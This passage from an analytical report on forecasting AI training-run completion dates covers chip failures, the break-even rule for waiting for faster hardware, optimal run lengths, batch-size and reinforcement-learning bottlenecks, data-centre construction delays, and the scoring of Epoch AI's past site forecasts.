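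Both results depend on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. Meta's 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would have one failure every 50 minutes, and restarting everything would still leave about 80% useful time. The 80% for the new method may be slightly too high, because in the test the failure and the group's return stopped the run for nearly five minutes in total, which would give 72%. The engineers had fixed two faults that caused about 90 seconds of this delay but had not yet repeated the test.

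Google's recovery methods have improved. *Gemini* (2023) describes keeping spare machines ready to replace broken ones. It also reports that Google expected "silent data corruption", in which a chip produces wrong answers without any error message, to affect training every week or two. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that finding such a chip could take many hours on earlier runs. It also describes a system that continues training with fewer chips after a failure. This loses tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines used to take 10 minutes or more. Rare cases where this system failed caused about half of the time that Gemini 2.5's run still lost.

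Silent corruption remains a problem. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven machines, but some investigations took several days.

Larger clusters will fail more often unless their parts become more reliable. Douillard and colleagues simulated a system in which each chip fails once a year on average, over three times the rate that Salpekar and colleagues expect. With data parallelism that can continue on fewer chips, useful time fell from 88% at 150,000 chips to 58% at 1.2 million. With eight independent learners, it fell only from 98% to 88%. The number of failures depends on the number of chips, not their H100e, so newer chips help because fewer are needed for the same capacity. A million H100e is about 400,000 GB200 chips.

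A new cluster is also likely to perform worse in its first weeks. Faulty processors were once the main cause of interruptions in Meta's recurring job, but fell to fourth after engineers fixed specific faults and removed unreliable machines. Developers seldom publish weekly utilisation, so the size of this early loss is a guess. If each block in the example started at half its normal speed and improved steadily to full speed over 30 days, it would lose 7.5 days of full-speed work, and the run would finish on day 136.

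### How the finish date responds to each input

Each row changes one input of the worked example, which otherwise finishes on day 129.

| Input | Less favourable | Finish day | More favourable | Finish day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready date of the second block | 30 days later | 144 | 30 days earlier | 114 |
| Ready date of the whole site | 30 days later | 159 | 30 days earlier | 99 |
| Compute needed | 10 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 212 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 84 |
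| Utilisation | 30% | 142 | 40% | 118 |
| Capacity of both blocks | Lower by a factor of 1.4 | 162 | Higher by a factor of 1.4 | 105 |
| Share given to the run | 80% | 149 | Already 100% | 129 |

The compute target has the largest effect here, and outsiders often don't know it to within a factor of two. The ready date matters more for a smaller run or a faster site, because the computing takes less time but a delay to the whole site still moves the finish by the same number of days.

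## When an earlier start beats faster chips

A developer that waits for faster chips finishes sooner only if those chips shorten the run by more than the wait. Whether they can depends on how long the run would take on the chips the developer already has.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a run takes L days on hardware that is ready now. The developer could instead wait d days for hardware that is k times as fast, and the run would then finish on day d + L/k. Waiting brings the finish date forward only if

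**d < L × (1 − 1/k)**

For a run that takes 100 days on the hardware available now:

| Speed of the later hardware | Waiting pays only if the wait is under |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33 days |
| 2 times | 50 days |
| 4 times | 75 days |
| 10 times | 90 days |
| Unlimited | 100 days |

Each doubling of chip speed saves half as many days as the one before. If a run would take 100 days on the older hardware, waiting 100 days for new chips can't make it finish sooner, however fast they are.

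The rule compares usable speeds. If a new cluster has twice the peak speed of the old one but runs at 28% utilisation instead of the old one's 35%, it is only 1.6 times as fast in practice. It is then worth waiting about 37 days for the new cluster, instead of 50.

The rule also applies to races between companies. The example site finishes its run on day 129. Suppose a rival's site opens on day 180 with 2 million H100e, twice what the example site has when complete, and has the same compute target and 35% utilisation. The rival's run takes only 42 days but finishes on about day 222, three months after the example site's. To tie, the rival would have had to open its site by day 87. Buying more chips wouldn't be enough to catch up, because however fast the site is, the run can't finish before the site opens on day 180.

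### An argument from astronomy

In December 1999, long before AI training runs were large, astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona worked out when to wait for a faster computer. Their paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, is playful in tone, but its mathematics is sound.

They assume that a researcher has a fixed budget, buys one computer and uses it until the job is done. By their version of Moore's law, the computing power that the budget buys doubles every 18 months. Waiting s months therefore makes the computer 2^(s/18) times as fast. With that value for k, the break-even rule becomes

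**N = s ÷ (1 − 2^(−s/18))**

where N is the number of months the job would take on today's computer, and s is the longest wait that doesn't delay the result. A job of 40 months, for example, allows a wait of about 25. As s shrinks towards zero, N doesn't shrink to zero with it but approaches 18 ÷ ln 2, or 26 months. Any job that would take less than 26 months finishes earliest if the researcher starts it immediately.

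For a job that would take N months on today's computer, where N is more than 26, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, after which the job takes 26 months on the new computer. For example, a job that would take 41.2 months today is best started in a year and finishes 38 months from now, so even a perfectly timed wait saves only about 8% of the time.

Other researchers adopted the rule. *Computational Asteroseismology* cites it as a limit on the calculations that anyone should attempt with current technology, and notes that processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since its authors finished building their own parallel computer. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument under the heading "When not to compute", and adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

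The threshold depends only on the rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar now grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. That is slower than the astronomers assumed, so the threshold rises to 40 months. Frontier training runs have taken a few months, so gradual hardware progress alone is no reason to delay them. An imminent new generation of chips can still be worth waiting for, because it brings a sudden jump in speed. In that case, the forecaster should apply the break-even rule using the actual date and speed of the new chips.

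### The best run length for a fixed deadline

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned the question around. Writing for Epoch, they asked when a developer with a fixed budget should start a run that has to end by a deadline T, if it wants to do as much computing as possible. If the developer buys its chips on the start date S, the run performs

**compute = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)**

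Here H₀ is the speed that the budget buys today, and g is the rate at which that speed grows.

Waiting a little longer has two effects. It raises the speed at the rate g, and it uses up part of the remaining time, T − S. The loss is small as a fraction of a long run and large as a fraction of a short one. The two effects balance when g = 1/(T − S), so the best run length is

**T − S = 1/g**

The astronomers' 26 months is the same quantity, for computers that double in speed every 18 months. They looked for the earliest date to finish a fixed amount of work, whereas Sevilla and colleagues looked for the most work that could be done by a fixed date. The best run length is the same for both problems.

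The growth rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Sevilla and colleagues used 0.28 for hardware, which corresponds to a doubling every 2.46 years. Algorithms also improve while a developer waits, so the same result takes less computing, and AI companies' budgets have been rising. When these trends combine, their growth rates add up and the best length for a training run gets shorter.

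| What improves | Combined growth rate per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budgets, with chips added during the run | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets, with chips added during the run | Not a simple sum | 10.2 months |

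An older copy of *The longest training run* gives 2.5 months for the fourth row, a mistake that Epoch corrected in 2023.

In the last two rows, the developer buys new chips as money comes in and adds them to the run. It then has no reason to wait for a larger budget before starting, so the fifth row does not include budget growth.

Sevilla and colleagues added the last row in May 2026, crediting Sebastian DeLorenzo with developing it. The developer can add chips during the run, but it may have to choose its training method at the start and keep it. The best length L, in years, then satisfies

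**g_H L (1 + g_S/G) + (g_S g_I/G²)(e^(GL) − 1) = 1**

where g_H, g_I and g_S are the growth rates of hardware, budgets and algorithms, and G = g_H + g_I. With rates of 0.281, 1.03 and 0.541, L is 0.85 years, or 10.2 months. That is shorter than the 1.2 years for hardware and algorithms alone, so growing budgets still matter. If most of the chips arrive late in the run, a developer that starts later loses little computing, and all of its chips then use a better algorithm.

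Sevilla and colleagues took their rate of algorithmic progress from older research on image recognition and suspected it was too low. Epoch AI has since replaced it with an estimate of threefold a year, with an interval of two to six. Combined with hardware progress of 1.35 times a year, this gives a best training run length of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2.

By the May 2026 formula, the update is not quite right to leave out rising budgets on the grounds that developers can add new chips during a run. Epoch's figures for frontier runs imply that total hardware speed grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, counting both faster chips and more of them. With that rate and the updated rates for hardware and algorithms, the formula gives about 7.4 months. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about algorithms.

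A developer also loses little by missing the best run length. In the simple model, a run half as long as the best one does 82% as much effective computing by the deadline, and a run twice as long does 74% as much. A three-month run still does about two-thirds as much as an 8.6-month run. Developers can therefore choose a shorter run for other reasons, such as finding mistakes sooner.

The theory also assumes that the developer buys its chips. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a customer renting a small part of a large cloud should instead wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent a huge number of chips.

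### Do developers follow the theory?

Epoch AI lists the training times of notable models published up to July 2025. These are the best-known large language models on the list, together with the two longest runs of any kind:

| Model | Published | Days of training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 |
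| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 |
| DreamerV3 (plays games) | January 2023 | 272 |
| OpenAI Five (plays games) | December 2019 | 296 |

The updated limit of 8.6 months is about 262 days. Every language model on the list finished training well within that limit, and Falcon-180B took the longest. The two systems that exceeded the limit used far less compute than the language models in the table.

Epoch finds that the training times of frontier language models have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. But Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 and took no longer to train, because xAI used a faster cluster. If training times grew at the same rate from Grok 3's 90 days, they would not reach the limit until the spring of 2028.

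Staying below the limit doesn't mean that developers plan their runs the way the theory describes. A student working with Epoch researchers tested this in 2023 on 95 training runs with enough data. The longest had taken six months, which was consistent with all of the theory's limits except the shortest. However, the theory's account of how developers choose a length did badly:

- The average run used a chip that had been on sale for two and a half years, and which gave about half as much computing per dollar as the best available.
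- If developers traded length against hardware quality, the longer runs in a given year should have used worse hardware. The data showed no such pattern, apart from one year with only four runs.
- Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that progress in hardware and software was too hard to predict for them to plan around it.

The test is stronger evidence against the theory as a description of behaviour than for it as an upper limit, since almost any theory with a limit above six months would have passed. The use of old chips is better evidence that the theory doesn't describe behaviour, because a developer that delayed its run to get better hardware would presumably have bought the best chips on sale.

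But we can't conclude much about frontier training runs from this test. Even its subset of larger runs had a threshold of only 10²⁰ FLOP, and GPT-4 took about 200,000 times that much. What a university group does with chips it already owns is also weak evidence of what a company will do when it builds a new campus for its next model.

The theory also counts the full price of the chips against a single run, although the owner can keep using them for years. This makes short runs on large clusters look more wasteful than they are. Hardware improves in jumps every year or two, so a three-month run delayed by a few weeks would usually use the same chips.

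The theory is therefore more useful for checking a forecast than for making one. If the blocks add up to a run of more than about nine months, the forecaster should suspect that the developer will add chips or train a smaller model. If they add up to three months, the theory gives no reason to change the forecast date.

### Why extra chips stop shortening a run

The calculations so far assume that doubling the number of chips halves the time a run takes. This can't hold indefinitely, because each training step, which processes one batch, starts from the parameters the previous step produced. A run therefore takes at least as long as its number of steps multiplied by the shortest possible time per step.

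Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. A batch gives an estimate of the direction in which to change the parameters, and once the estimate is accurate, more data barely improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula from earlier research for the progress that a step makes with a batch of size b:

**progress = maximum progress ÷ (1 + B/b)**

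B is called the critical batch size. A batch of size B gives half the maximum progress per step. Doubling the batch to 2B doubles the computing in each step but increases progress per step by only a third, to two-thirds of the maximum.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the limit on two open language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They continued training saved copies from different stages with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't make the model worse. In both models, the limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. They then trained the smaller model with batches that grew along with the limit. This took 43% fewer steps and gave a slightly better result.

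For example, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train and uses all its parameters on every token would process about 130 trillion tokens at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. With batches of 17 million tokens, training would take nearly 8 million steps. To finish in 42 days, as the rival does, the run would have to complete each step in less than half a second.

Each training step also has a minimum length. Training passes data through the model's layers in order, then works back through them to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each operation in this sequence takes at least 9 millionths of a second, including the time for chips to communicate. On that assumption, a step for a model with 100 blocks of layers takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second, however many chips the developer has.

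Long before a run reaches that limit, chips start to wait for data from memory and from each other. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100 clusters and found that utilisation started to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. Runs above 2 × 10³¹ FLOP were impossible at any utilisation.

In their equations, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time available, so halving the time cuts the limit to a quarter. If the limit is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for three months, it is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for about 45 days. The rival's 42-day run would be close to the point where adding chips reduces efficiency.

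Beyond that point, doubling the number of chips makes the run only about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast while data transfer limits its speed. By the break-even rule, the extra chips are then worth waiting 37 to 41 days for a run that would otherwise take 100 days, instead of the 50 days they would be worth if they doubled its speed. Once communication delays limit the run's speed, extra chips don't help at all.

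Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect these limits to be off by one or two orders of magnitude. They assumed batches of about 4 million tokens. The limit grows with the square of the batch size, so batches of 17 million tokens, as in Merrill and colleagues' measurements, would raise it nearly eighteenfold. Faster links between chips would also raise it. With the fastest growth in batch size that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered, the limit would be too high to matter for any foreseeable run.

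As developers run out of high-quality text, they may have to train repeatedly on the same text, which could make the problem worse. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that this kind of training works best with small batches. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned best with batches of about 260,000 tokens, roughly a third to a fifth of what existing formulas recommend. When there was time for many steps, 16 chips with small batches produced a better model than 64 chips with large ones.

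Min also extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. For the model to learn almost everything it could from the text, training would take 340 million steps, or 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. Using eight times as many chips would make the steps 3.75 times as fast, cutting the run to about six years, and adding more chips than that wouldn't help. Min calls the example illustrative, since the largest model in the experiments was about a fiftieth of that size. No company would wait that long, so in practice it would shorten the run by using larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model.

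### Reinforcement learning has to wait for the slowest attempt

RL has a different bottleneck. In the simplest arrangement, the model makes a batch of attempts at its tasks, and training continues only when all of them have finished, so one long attempt can hold up the whole cluster. *Heddle* (2026) reports that when a model was timed on coding tasks, its slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median.

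*BatchGen* (2026) reports that generating attempts took 60–80% of RL training time, and that the last few attempts accounted for 30–80% of that. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives 18% to 64% of all RL time, during which most of the chips had little to do. If extra chips couldn't shorten this part, even an unlimited number would make RL only 1.6 to 5.6 times as fast. *WAR* (2026) likewise concludes that adding machines isn't enough, because long attempts can still leave many idle.

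The problem grows as developers train models on longer tasks. *KLong* (2026) describes single tasks that can take more than 12 hours as too long for ordinary RL. Its training method uses a short time limit at first and raises it in stages. If each of 48 updates had to wait for a 12-hour task, the run would take at least 24 days on any number of chips.

Better scheduling can recover some of this time. *QwenGyre* (2026) describes a system that moves chips between generating attempts and updating the model as demand changes, and learns from partial work when a task runs out of time. The system trained a 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 in 48 steps, raising the model's score on a coding benchmark from 52.5% to 58.5%. It was up to 1.85 times as fast as a system that used the same chips for both jobs in turn. Even so, if a run includes a lot of RL on long tasks, a site with twice the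 chips may not finish that part in half the time.

### When the later, faster site wins

The strongest reason to wait for better chips is a shortage of power. Enlarging a grid connection can take years, and until then a site can increase its computing capacity only by doing more computing per watt. New chips then have to replace old ones rather than add to them, so a larger budget doesn't help.

Google's Omaha buildings show how much this matters, because they all have the same power but different generations of chips. Suppose a developer used just one such building for a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 35% utilisation. The table shows when the run would finish with the chips of each period, based on Epoch's capacity estimates and projections.

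| Chips installed | H100e | Length of run | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 48,000 | 4.8 years | August 2029 |
| June 2026 | 111,000 | 2.1 years | June 2028 |
| January 2028 | 304,000 | 9 months | October 2028 |
| July 2028 | 401,000 | 7 months | January 2029 |

Waiting 19 months for the chips of June 2026 would bring the finish forward by more than a year. Waiting longer would lose part of that gain. This agrees with the theory of the best run length. Compute per megawatt in the table grows about 1.8 times a year, so 1/g is about 1.7 years, and the run that finishes first is the one whose length is closest to that. No developer would put so large a run in so small a building, but the same reasoning applies to any site that has little power for the size of its run.

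More efficient chips also speed up everything else the site does, including experiments, RL and serving customers. A developer that cares about all of this should use the chips' useful life in the break-even rule instead of the length of one run. If chips last four years and the next generation does twice as much per watt, waiting less than two years would increase the total computing done over those four years. Few developers would wait close to two years, though, because they would have no chips to train models or serve customers with in the meantime.

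Very large targets also favour the faster site. In the race between the example site and its rival, the smaller site has an average ready date of day 45 and performs 1 million H100e-days of work per day when complete. The rival is ready on day 180 and performs 2 million. The two finish together if the run needs

**(180 − 45) ÷ (1/1 − 1/2) = 270 million H100e-days**

At 35% utilisation, that is 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, just over three times the original target. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will pass this size in the second half of 2027.

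With a target of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the run needs 501 million H100e-days, and the later site wins clearly:

| Site | Days of computing | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100e, half ready on day 0 and half on day 90 | 546 | Day 546 |
| 2 million H100e, ready on day 180 | 251 | Day 431 |

The rival starts six months later but finishes almost four months earlier. Its run takes a little over eight months, within Epoch's limit, while the smaller site would need 18 months. A developer with only the smaller site would probably choose a smaller target.

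A company that controlled both sites wouldn't have to choose between them. It could start on the smaller site, complete 135 million H100e-days by day 180, and then move a saved copy of the model to the larger site. The run would finish on day 363, more than two months earlier than if the company had waited for the larger site. If the two sites could work together from day 180, it would finish on day 302. The break-even rule therefore applies to rivals, and to developers that have to choose one set of chips for the whole run. If a developer can move its run to better hardware partway through, waiting to start doesn't make the run finish sooner unless a better training method arrives in the meantime.

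## Putting probabilities on the dates

The ready dates are guesses, although the calculations so far treat them as known. A schedule that combines several guesses tends to be too early, even if each guess is unbiased.

### Why best guesses combine into an early date

Suppose a block needs a grid connection and a finished building, both due on 1 June. Each is as likely to be early as late, independently of the other. The block is ready by 1 June only if neither is late, which has a probability of one quarter.

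The table shows how large this effect is if every item is due on the same day and each item's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three months.

| Items that must all arrive | Chance that all are on time | Expected delay, months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 6% | 3.1 |

For two items, the expected delay is the standard deviation divided by √π, so doubling the uncertainty doubles the delay.

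The expected delay is smaller if one of the two items is due well before the other. Moving one item three months earlier cuts the expected delay from 1.7 months to 0.6, and moving it six months earlier cuts the delay to less than a week. At Port Washington, where the power is due long after the first buildings, a forecaster can mostly ignore this effect and concentrate on when the power will arrive. The effect matters most for a developer that schedules everything to arrive together so that no expensive chips sit idle.

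Shared causes also reduce the effect. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected delay falls to 1.2 months.

Real delays are also lopsided, because a building can easily open a year late but rarely opens a year early. If an item has an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of arriving a year late, its most likely delay is zero but its average delay is 2.4 months. A forecaster who enters the most likely date for each item is therefore using dates that are too early on average, even before combining them.

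### How utilities discount requests for power

Utilities have long dealt with customers who request more power than they use, or who request power and never build. The corrections they make for this are a useful starting point for forecasting blocks of capacity.

The California Energy Commission, which forecasts the state's electricity demand, starts from the applications that data centres send to their utilities. Cooper (2025), in *2025 IEPR Preliminary Data Center Forecast*, lists three adjustments:

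- **Utilisation factor:** a site's actual peak demand as a share of the capacity it requested. The Commission uses 67%. This has nothing to do with the utilisation of chips in a training run.
- **Confidence level:** the probability that the developer completes the project.
- **Ramp:** the number of years the site takes to reach full capacity.

Multiplying them gives the expected demand:

**expected peak = requested capacity × 67% × confidence × share of the ramp completed**

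Suppose a developer requests 100 MW, the Commission gives the project a 50% chance, and demand rises in a straight line over five years. The expected peak in the third year is 100 × 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 20 MW. The 50% and the five years are illustrative assumptions, but slides from the California Energy Commission (2026) include a linear ramp.

Applications can be unreliable. The California Energy Commission's *Data Center Forecast* (2025) took the load ramps for one large utility, PG&E, from developers' schedules. PG&E then reported substantially more requested capacity in December than it had in September. Commenters complained that the forecast was too low, but there were also concerns about double-counting, because a developer could apply in several places for one project.

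The California Energy Commission's *Data Center Methodology Memo* (2026) applies different confidence levels to the same applications in two scenarios, because statewide and local planners have different needs. Successful and failed projects average out across a whole state, but a local substation has to serve either the whole site or none of it. Forecasting a training run is more like planning the substation. If there is a 50% chance of a 100 MW building, a forecaster who counts it as 50 MW will get a finish date that matches neither outcome.

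In Texas, ERCOT has adjusted for both size and delay. It treats signed contracts differently from "officer letter" loads, where an officer of the local utility vouches for a customer that hasn't signed. ERCOT's *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025 2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) cut all new data-centre requests to 49.8% of their size, cut officer-letter loads to 55.4%, and delayed everything by 180 days. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) describes a gentler version, which the state regulator approved for planning transmission lines. For a data centre that requests 100 MW, the two versions give:

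| | Signed contract | Officer letter only |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's adjusted forecast, April 2025 | 49.8 MW, 180 days late | 27.6 MW, 180 days late |
| Approved for transmission planning, June 2025 | 100 MW, on time | 27.6 MW, on time |

The approved version presumably counts contracts in full because building too few lines is worse for a grid operator than building too many. A forecaster of training runs has no such reason to prefer high figures.

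The 55.4% is the observed share of officer-letter load due in 2024 that was in service by February 2025. The other 44.6% includes projects that were only late, so it isn't a cancellation rate. Projects due in January 2024 also had nearly a year longer to open than those due in December. Applying the 55.4% and then adding 180 days probably counts some delays twice.

These percentages may soon be out of date. ERCOT's preliminary forecast for 2026, which adds up what the utilities reported, has peak demand reaching 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, compared with a Texas record of about 85 GW. ERCOT's chief executive said he expected the real figure to be lower, according to Utility Dive. On 18 May, ERCOT (2026) asked the regulator to approve one of two adjustments to the forecast, one of which would scale large computing loads by the share of past projects that were energised.

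### How often projects slip

The most widely quoted estimate, from Sightline Climate (2026), is that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due worldwide in 2026 won't open by the end of the year. Sightline tracks 777 data centres larger than 50 MW, announced since 2024, with a total capacity of 190 GW. About 140 projects, totalling at least 16 GW, were due in 2026, but only 5 GW of that was under construction.

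The estimate is hard to reconcile with these counts. If half of the 16 GW slips, the 8 GW that opens would include 3 GW that showed no sign of construction in February. If 30% slips, about 6 GW of the capacity that opens would have shown no sign of construction then. Sightline says construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so little of this capacity should be able to open in 2026. Either the estimate is too optimistic or Sightline missed some construction, as Knuhtsen and colleagues claim. Even if half the capacity is late, the 8 GW opening in 2026 would exceed the nearly 6 GW that Axios reports came online in 2025.

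The record for 2025 is firmer because the year is over. According to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026), companies had planned to open 110 projects that year, but 26% were late and another 10% quietly got new target dates. A tracker that overwrites the old dates would count that 10% as on time.

Sightline's own statement applies the 26% to capacity, not projects. The two measures can differ widely. *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1* (Data Centre & Network News, 2026) reports the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's finding that 53% of US projects had passed the permitting stage but held only 32% of planned capacity. Larger projects tend to be less advanced, so a delay rate measured by capacity would probably be higher than one measured by number of projects.

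Outright cancellation looks rare. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline had counted nine cancellations, which would be about 1% of 777 projects. But many of those projects haven't reached their opening dates, and some are abandoned without an announcement. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Data City, a planned 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW was due in 2026. They found no news of it since the launch and no sign of building work in satellite images.

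Delay rates also depend on who publishes dates. The developer QTS lists the status of its projects, which shows that about a quarter of its nearly 5 GW was still under construction despite a commitment to open it by the end of 2025. Amazon, Meta and Vantage don't share their timelines. Delays can't be measured against dates that were never published, so published delay rates are more representative of open companies and of newcomers that announce ambitious dates for publicity. Sightline finds the most delays among smaller and newer developers.

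Later articles have also changed how the estimate is described. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, applies the worldwide estimate to the United States and changes "delayed" to "delayed or canceled". Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports the same 777 sites, 16 GW and 5 GW in late July but attributes them to another firm, Currence. Because the numbers hadn't changed in five months, the July article isn't new evidence that the delays were continuing.

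The 30–50% estimate is probably too pessimistic for a site with walls and a power contract, because it relies heavily on projects that had barely started. The 2025 record of roughly one project in four is a better starting point for the chance of missing a published date, but it doesn't show how long the delays last.

Knuhtsen and colleagues report how long some projects were delayed. Nebius's New Jersey campus was due to get its first 25 MW in July 2025 and got it around October. The first 50 MW was due in September and took until January or February 2026, a delay of four or five months. The Oracle campus in New Mexico was planned to operate in late 2026, but the estimate is now 2029 because the gas pipeline has no approved route. Knuhtsen and colleagues chose these projects because they went wrong, so averaging them would overstate the usual delay. The cases do show that equipment problems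 tend to delay a project by months, while a missing source of power can delay it by years.

### Two "delays" of 12 days and several years

Two projects that made headlines in 2026 show how much the word "delay" can cover.

In August, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026) reported that Georgia Power had postponed the start of its 25-year contract to supply OpenAI's site in Effingham County. The start moved by 12 days, to 26 August, after state regulators signalled that they would object to the terms.

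The regulator's staff accepted the contract that day, about an hour before the deadline, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026). CBS News' *Georgia Power gets clearance to serve OpenAI's massive AI data center* reports that Georgia Power will supply up to 3,200 MW in phases from 2028 to 2032. Nothing in these reports suggests that the 12 days changed the date of the first phase, so a forecaster should enter zero slippage.

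The contract's terms matter more to the forecast than the postponement does. Georgia Power can cut the site's supply by up to 1,000 MW, nearly a third of the total, when grid demand is high. It must also tell the regulator within 15 days if a large data-centre customer cancels, which would give forecasters an early and reliable signal.

Nscale's site at Loughton, in Essex, England, is the opposite case. The company first planned to open it in 2026. Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands and bill fears* reported in March that the date had moved to the second quarter of 2027. Nscale attributed the delay to a switch to newer Nvidia chips. Construction hadn't started, and the site was still a scaffolding yard.

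TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026) then reported that the local network company couldn't supply enough power until the early 2030s. ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply* (2026) cites a press report that gives the date as "early to mid-2030s" and adds that Microsoft, the only customer, has withdrawn. Nscale says it remains committed to the site and is looking for other sources of power.

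Loughton might still count as delayed in a database, but it is no use for a training run planned for 2027. A forecaster should treat any block that slips past the end of the forecast period as cancelled, even if its owner calls it delayed. Loughton also shows the danger of updating a forecast only for the item in the news. Moving the expected opening by a few months for the new chips did not make sense, because the power was not going to be available.

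### Scoring a past forecast

The track record of earlier forecasts by the same method is a better guide to the errors in a forecast. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power and when the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would open.

Epoch later listed site capacities in H100e instead of power, so scoring the forecasts requires a conversion. At the ratio of H100e to IT power in Abilene's first building, 1 GW of facility power corresponds to 0.88 million H100e if peak PUE is 1.4, or 1.03 million if it is 1.2. The slippage in the table is measured from the middle of the forecast month.

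| Site and milestone | Forecast | Later evidence | Slippage, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle, 1 GW | January 2026 | Passed 1 GW in March 2026 | About 2 |
| Colossus 2, 1 GW | February 2026 | Well short on 6 April, past it by 15 June | 2 to 4 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville, "borderline" 1 GW | March 2026 | Second half of capacity projected for 14 June | 3 or more |
| Meta Prometheus, 1 GW | May 2026 | 0.76 million H100e on 28 May; 1 million projected for 1 October | About 3 to 5 |
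| Stargate Abilene, 1 GW | July 2026 | Six buildings by 10 September; all eight projected for 1 November | About 3.5 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | March 2026 | No capacity on 28 January, 450,000 H100e on 16 April | At most 1 |

The average slippage is a little under three months. Fairwater may have opened on time, but none of the other five did. If Epoch's errors had been equally likely in either direction, the average should have been closer to zero. Six sites, some of which share suppliers and chips, give reasonable evidence of a bias but only weak evidence of its exact size. The average slippage is also about what we would expect from the table of combined guesses for three or four items due together.

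The forecasts still did much better than company announcements. Every site was built, and the dates were off by months rather than years. But Epoch had chosen sites that were already well advanced, so forecasts would probably be less accurate for a campus where construction hasn't started.

Several changes in method make the scores less exact:

- Epoch has changed how it converts between kinds of power. In November 2025 it used a typical ratio of 1.3 between facility power and IT power. It now uses peak values of 1.2 or 1.4.
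- The "Fayetteville" site appears to be the one that Epoch now calls Fairwater Atlanta. Its full 740,000 H100e would need only about 720 to 840 MW of facility power at the ratios above, so it may not have reached 1 GW even now.
- At Prometheus, Epoch later removed a building that turned out not to be for AI. Some of the apparent delay is therefore an error in the size of the site.
- The later dates are mostly Epoch's own estimates, which it sometimes corrects, as it did for Abilene's second building.
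- The dates for Fayetteville, for Prometheus at 1 million H100e and for Abilene's last two buildings were projections when Epoch recorded them. More slippage would make the scores worse.

### A recipe for simulation

A simulation combines all these uncertainties by generating thousands of possible futures, calculating the finish date in each, and counting how often each date occurs. Epoch AI did something similar to test its estimate of how fast the largest sites are growing, running 1,000 simulations with random errors in its dates and sizes.

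For each simulated future:

1. Draw the shared shocks. Decide at random whether there is a transformer shortage, a regulator's pause or a faulty generation of chips, and how long each one lasts.
2. Draw a ready date for each block. If the forecaster has separate estimates for power, building, chips and network, draw each of them and take the latest. Then add any shock that affects that block.
3. Draw a size for each block.
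4. Draw whether the developer cancels the block. If so, leave it out.
5. Add up the compute day by day, as before, until it reaches the target, and record the finish date.

After simulating 10,000 futures, the forecaster sorts the finish dates from earliest to latest. The 1,000th date is the 10th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,000th is the 90th percentile. If the compute never reaches the target in some futures, the forecaster should report how often that happens instead of dropping them.

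Epoch publishes error bands that can serve as inputs. It expects the true value to fall inside them 80% of the time.

| Type of site | Capacity within a factor of | Date within | Standard deviation of the date, if normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the world at the time | 1.3 | 3 months | 2.3 months |
| Others | 1.5 | 6 months | 4.7 months |

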